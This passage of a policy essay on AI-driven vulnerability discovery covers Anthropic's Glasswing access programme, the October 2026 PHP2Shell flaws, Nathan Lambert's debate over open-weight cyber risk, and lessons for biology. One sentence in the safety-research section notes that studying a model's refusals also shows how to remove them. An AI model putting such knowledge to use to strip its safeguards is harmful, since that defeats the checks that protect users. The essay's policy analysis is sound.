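Early access also depends on someone choosing the right defenders. The closed services blocked Hugging Face's investigation even though the company is central to the AI industry. Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June to organisations in energy, water and healthcare, and in October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply. This is little help to someone who learns of an attack on a Saturday night and has not already applied.

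In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's results on trust. He found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had been patched and complained that the company withheld the details. Anthropic now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so people can later check that nobody altered the finding. This answers part of the complaint, but outsiders still can't examine most of the flaws.

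The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies, while measures to make computer systems harder to attack are underfunded. Glasswing's budget gives some support to the claim about funding. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can cover finding flaws and writing fixes, but not paying volunteers to review the fixes.

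Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, warned in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models let attackers look for flaws where no provider can see them. Yet in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) opposed tight limits on either open or closed models. He reasons that attackers already have open models, that defenders are far more numerous and own far more chips, and that the outcome depends on who adopts AI fastest. His argument is strong for widening access to closed models, which their operators can monitor, but weaker for releasing a stronger open model, because that also gives attackers something they did not have.

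### October 2026

In October 2026, defenders had to quickly repair two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that security researchers had discovered them in audits using OpenAI's and Google's models.

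Word of the flaws leaked before a fix was ready. Amazon found that one of its decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, and until then sites had few good options. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice from that day, including a PHP developer's warning that the only real protection was to update. Many sites went offline until they could update. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fixes.

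Reports of what followed differ on the scale of the attacks, but they can both be right, because attackers may try thousands of servers and get into very few. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that "mass activity" began shortly after the fixes came out. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but found no wave of successful attacks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reported attempts from only nine internet addresses in 48 hours. The decoys used to collect that data could record an attempt but not be broken into, so the data don't show how often real attacks succeeded. An intruder may also have installed a hidden way back in and not used it yet.

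Defenders apparently avoided the worst, mostly through warnings, shutdowns and hurried updates. The contribution of open weights is less clear. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 about seven weeks before the first known attempt, but the researchers had used closed models, and the leak gave attackers a starting point that required no AI. The events of October are therefore better evidence of how quickly people can repair software than of the effects of open release.

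The PHP emergency also showed that finding a flaw does not get it fixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a small group of PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years. A better search tool could not have helped them with a problem they already knew about, though a tool that wrote and tested a fix might have. Days after the emergency, researchers revealed another serious PHP flaw, which did not get an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). GitLab, a service where programmers store code, also disclosed critical flaws that month. People began to call the month "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

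### Lambert's prediction

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of hacking ability and its weights had been public for over a month, but Lambert saw little sign of disaster. He expected more attacks, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

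After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his prediction but admitted to being nervous about it. He said that "fine" had meant an expensive and difficult adjustment for the software industry, and conceded that the word undersold this to anyone who wasn't expecting turbulence. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He pointed out that a flaw is only one part of an attack. To use Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

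Some of Lambert's critics replied that nobody serious had forecast a catastrophe. Lambert quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. Lambert thought the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast of "chaos" was more reasonable, and noted that so far the chaos had mostly affected companies that run large digital services.

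A better reply is that Glasswing's partners had been searching their software for about 20 weeks by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the model before the partners made most of their repairs. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are therefore weak evidence about what an April leak would have done, and they may even show that delaying access worked.

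Settling the dispute would require monthly figures. Norway's successful cyberattacks tripled in six months, which could mean steady growth of about 20% a month or a sudden jump in a single month. Steady growth would fit Lambert's acceleration, while a jump just after a strong open release would fit the critics' forecast. Lambert would be wrong if, within a few months of such a release, serious breaches or losses rose to several times their earlier trend and stayed there, and investigators traced much of the rise to open models. The critics would be wrong if criminals used GLM-5.3 and its successors widely for a year or more and serious harm stayed close to its earlier trend.

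Neither Lambert nor his critics have said how large a rise in damage would count as evidence against open release. Without a number, Lambert can describe almost any damage short of collapse as turbulence, and his critics can always say that the next model will be dangerous.

### Who gets the benefit

Large companies have gained most so far. They own their code, employ people to repair it and can send updates to customers themselves. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release after joining Glasswing. In *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* (Zorz, 2026), Akshay Joshi of the World Economic Forum says the security gap between large and small companies is widening.

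Volunteer maintainers receive the reports but lack the staff to handle them. Many were already coping with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports when Glasswing began, and some asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to design patches. Open weights could make this worse, because anyone can run a model over a project and send its maintainers the results. They could also help if the people who send reports include a tested fix, or if maintainers use a model to discard the bad ones. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai defends open release by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too.

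Open models have a price advantage. Once the free credits run out, Mythos Preview costs Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about eight times Kimi K3's price at launch. But running a model privately can take a lot of hardware. The compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used takes up roughly 400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of five or six Nvidia H100 chips. Hugging Face already had the machines to run it, but a village clinic would not.

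Hospitals and other small organisations mostly use software written by others, so their difficulty is installing fixes. PHP2Shell affected versions of PHP going back to 5.4, but the official fixes covered only the four newest series. Programmers also adapted the fix for versions 7.4 to 8.1. Anyone on a version older than 7.4 had to upgrade, which can break a website built for the old version. Arghire reported that many servers still ran outdated versions. A hospital may face the same problem with a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software. An AI model can identify the danger, but the hospital still has to replace the scanner or disconnect it from the network.

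Such organisations may gain more from a good hosting company than from a model of their own, because a host can update thousands of customers' websites at once.

### Safety research

Open models also help researchers study AI itself. Someone with the weights can measure what happens inside a model, retrain it and repeat another team's experiment on the same version. Brach and colleagues' comparison of Moltbook with Reddit and El and Zou's election training both depended on such access. The same access also creates a risk, because people who learn how a model's refusals work also learn how to remove them.

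Lambert told Turing Post that he expects open models to drive the next ten years of AI research. He was speaking of AI research in general, which includes making models more capable as well as safer. Much of the safety work uses small models, because few universities can afford to retrain one the size of K3, and the results may not hold for the largest systems.

Outsiders can also study closed models if the developer gives them access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assess its models' behaviour. They could examine a research model that OpenAI would never have published. But OpenAI chose the researchers, whereas nobody needs permission to test GLM-5.3. Access granted by a developer can therefore replace open weights more easily for a particular investigation than for research the developer did not think of or would not welcome.

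### From software to biology

Experience with software applies only partly to biology, because the steps take such different amounts of time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days later, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until 18 December, 340 days later. Even an AI model that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved only two days.

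Health agencies hope to cut the time from identifying a new virus to having a vaccine to 100 days. An outbreak that doubles every week would double 14 times in that period, growing more than 16,000-fold if nothing slowed it. Early detection matters for the same reason. If cases double weekly, finding an outbreak two weeks sooner means facing a quarter as many. In Wuhan, people fell ill in early December 2019, and China reported the cluster to the World Health Organization on 31 December. AI models, open or closed, could help spot unusual patterns in hospital records or sewage samples, but only where somebody collects the samples.

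Defenses reach people unevenly in biology as well. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine. A head start like the 20 weeks that Glasswing's partners had would have covered less than half of the 340 days Moderna needed for its vaccine, and a company cannot begin work on a vaccine for a virus that nobody has seen.
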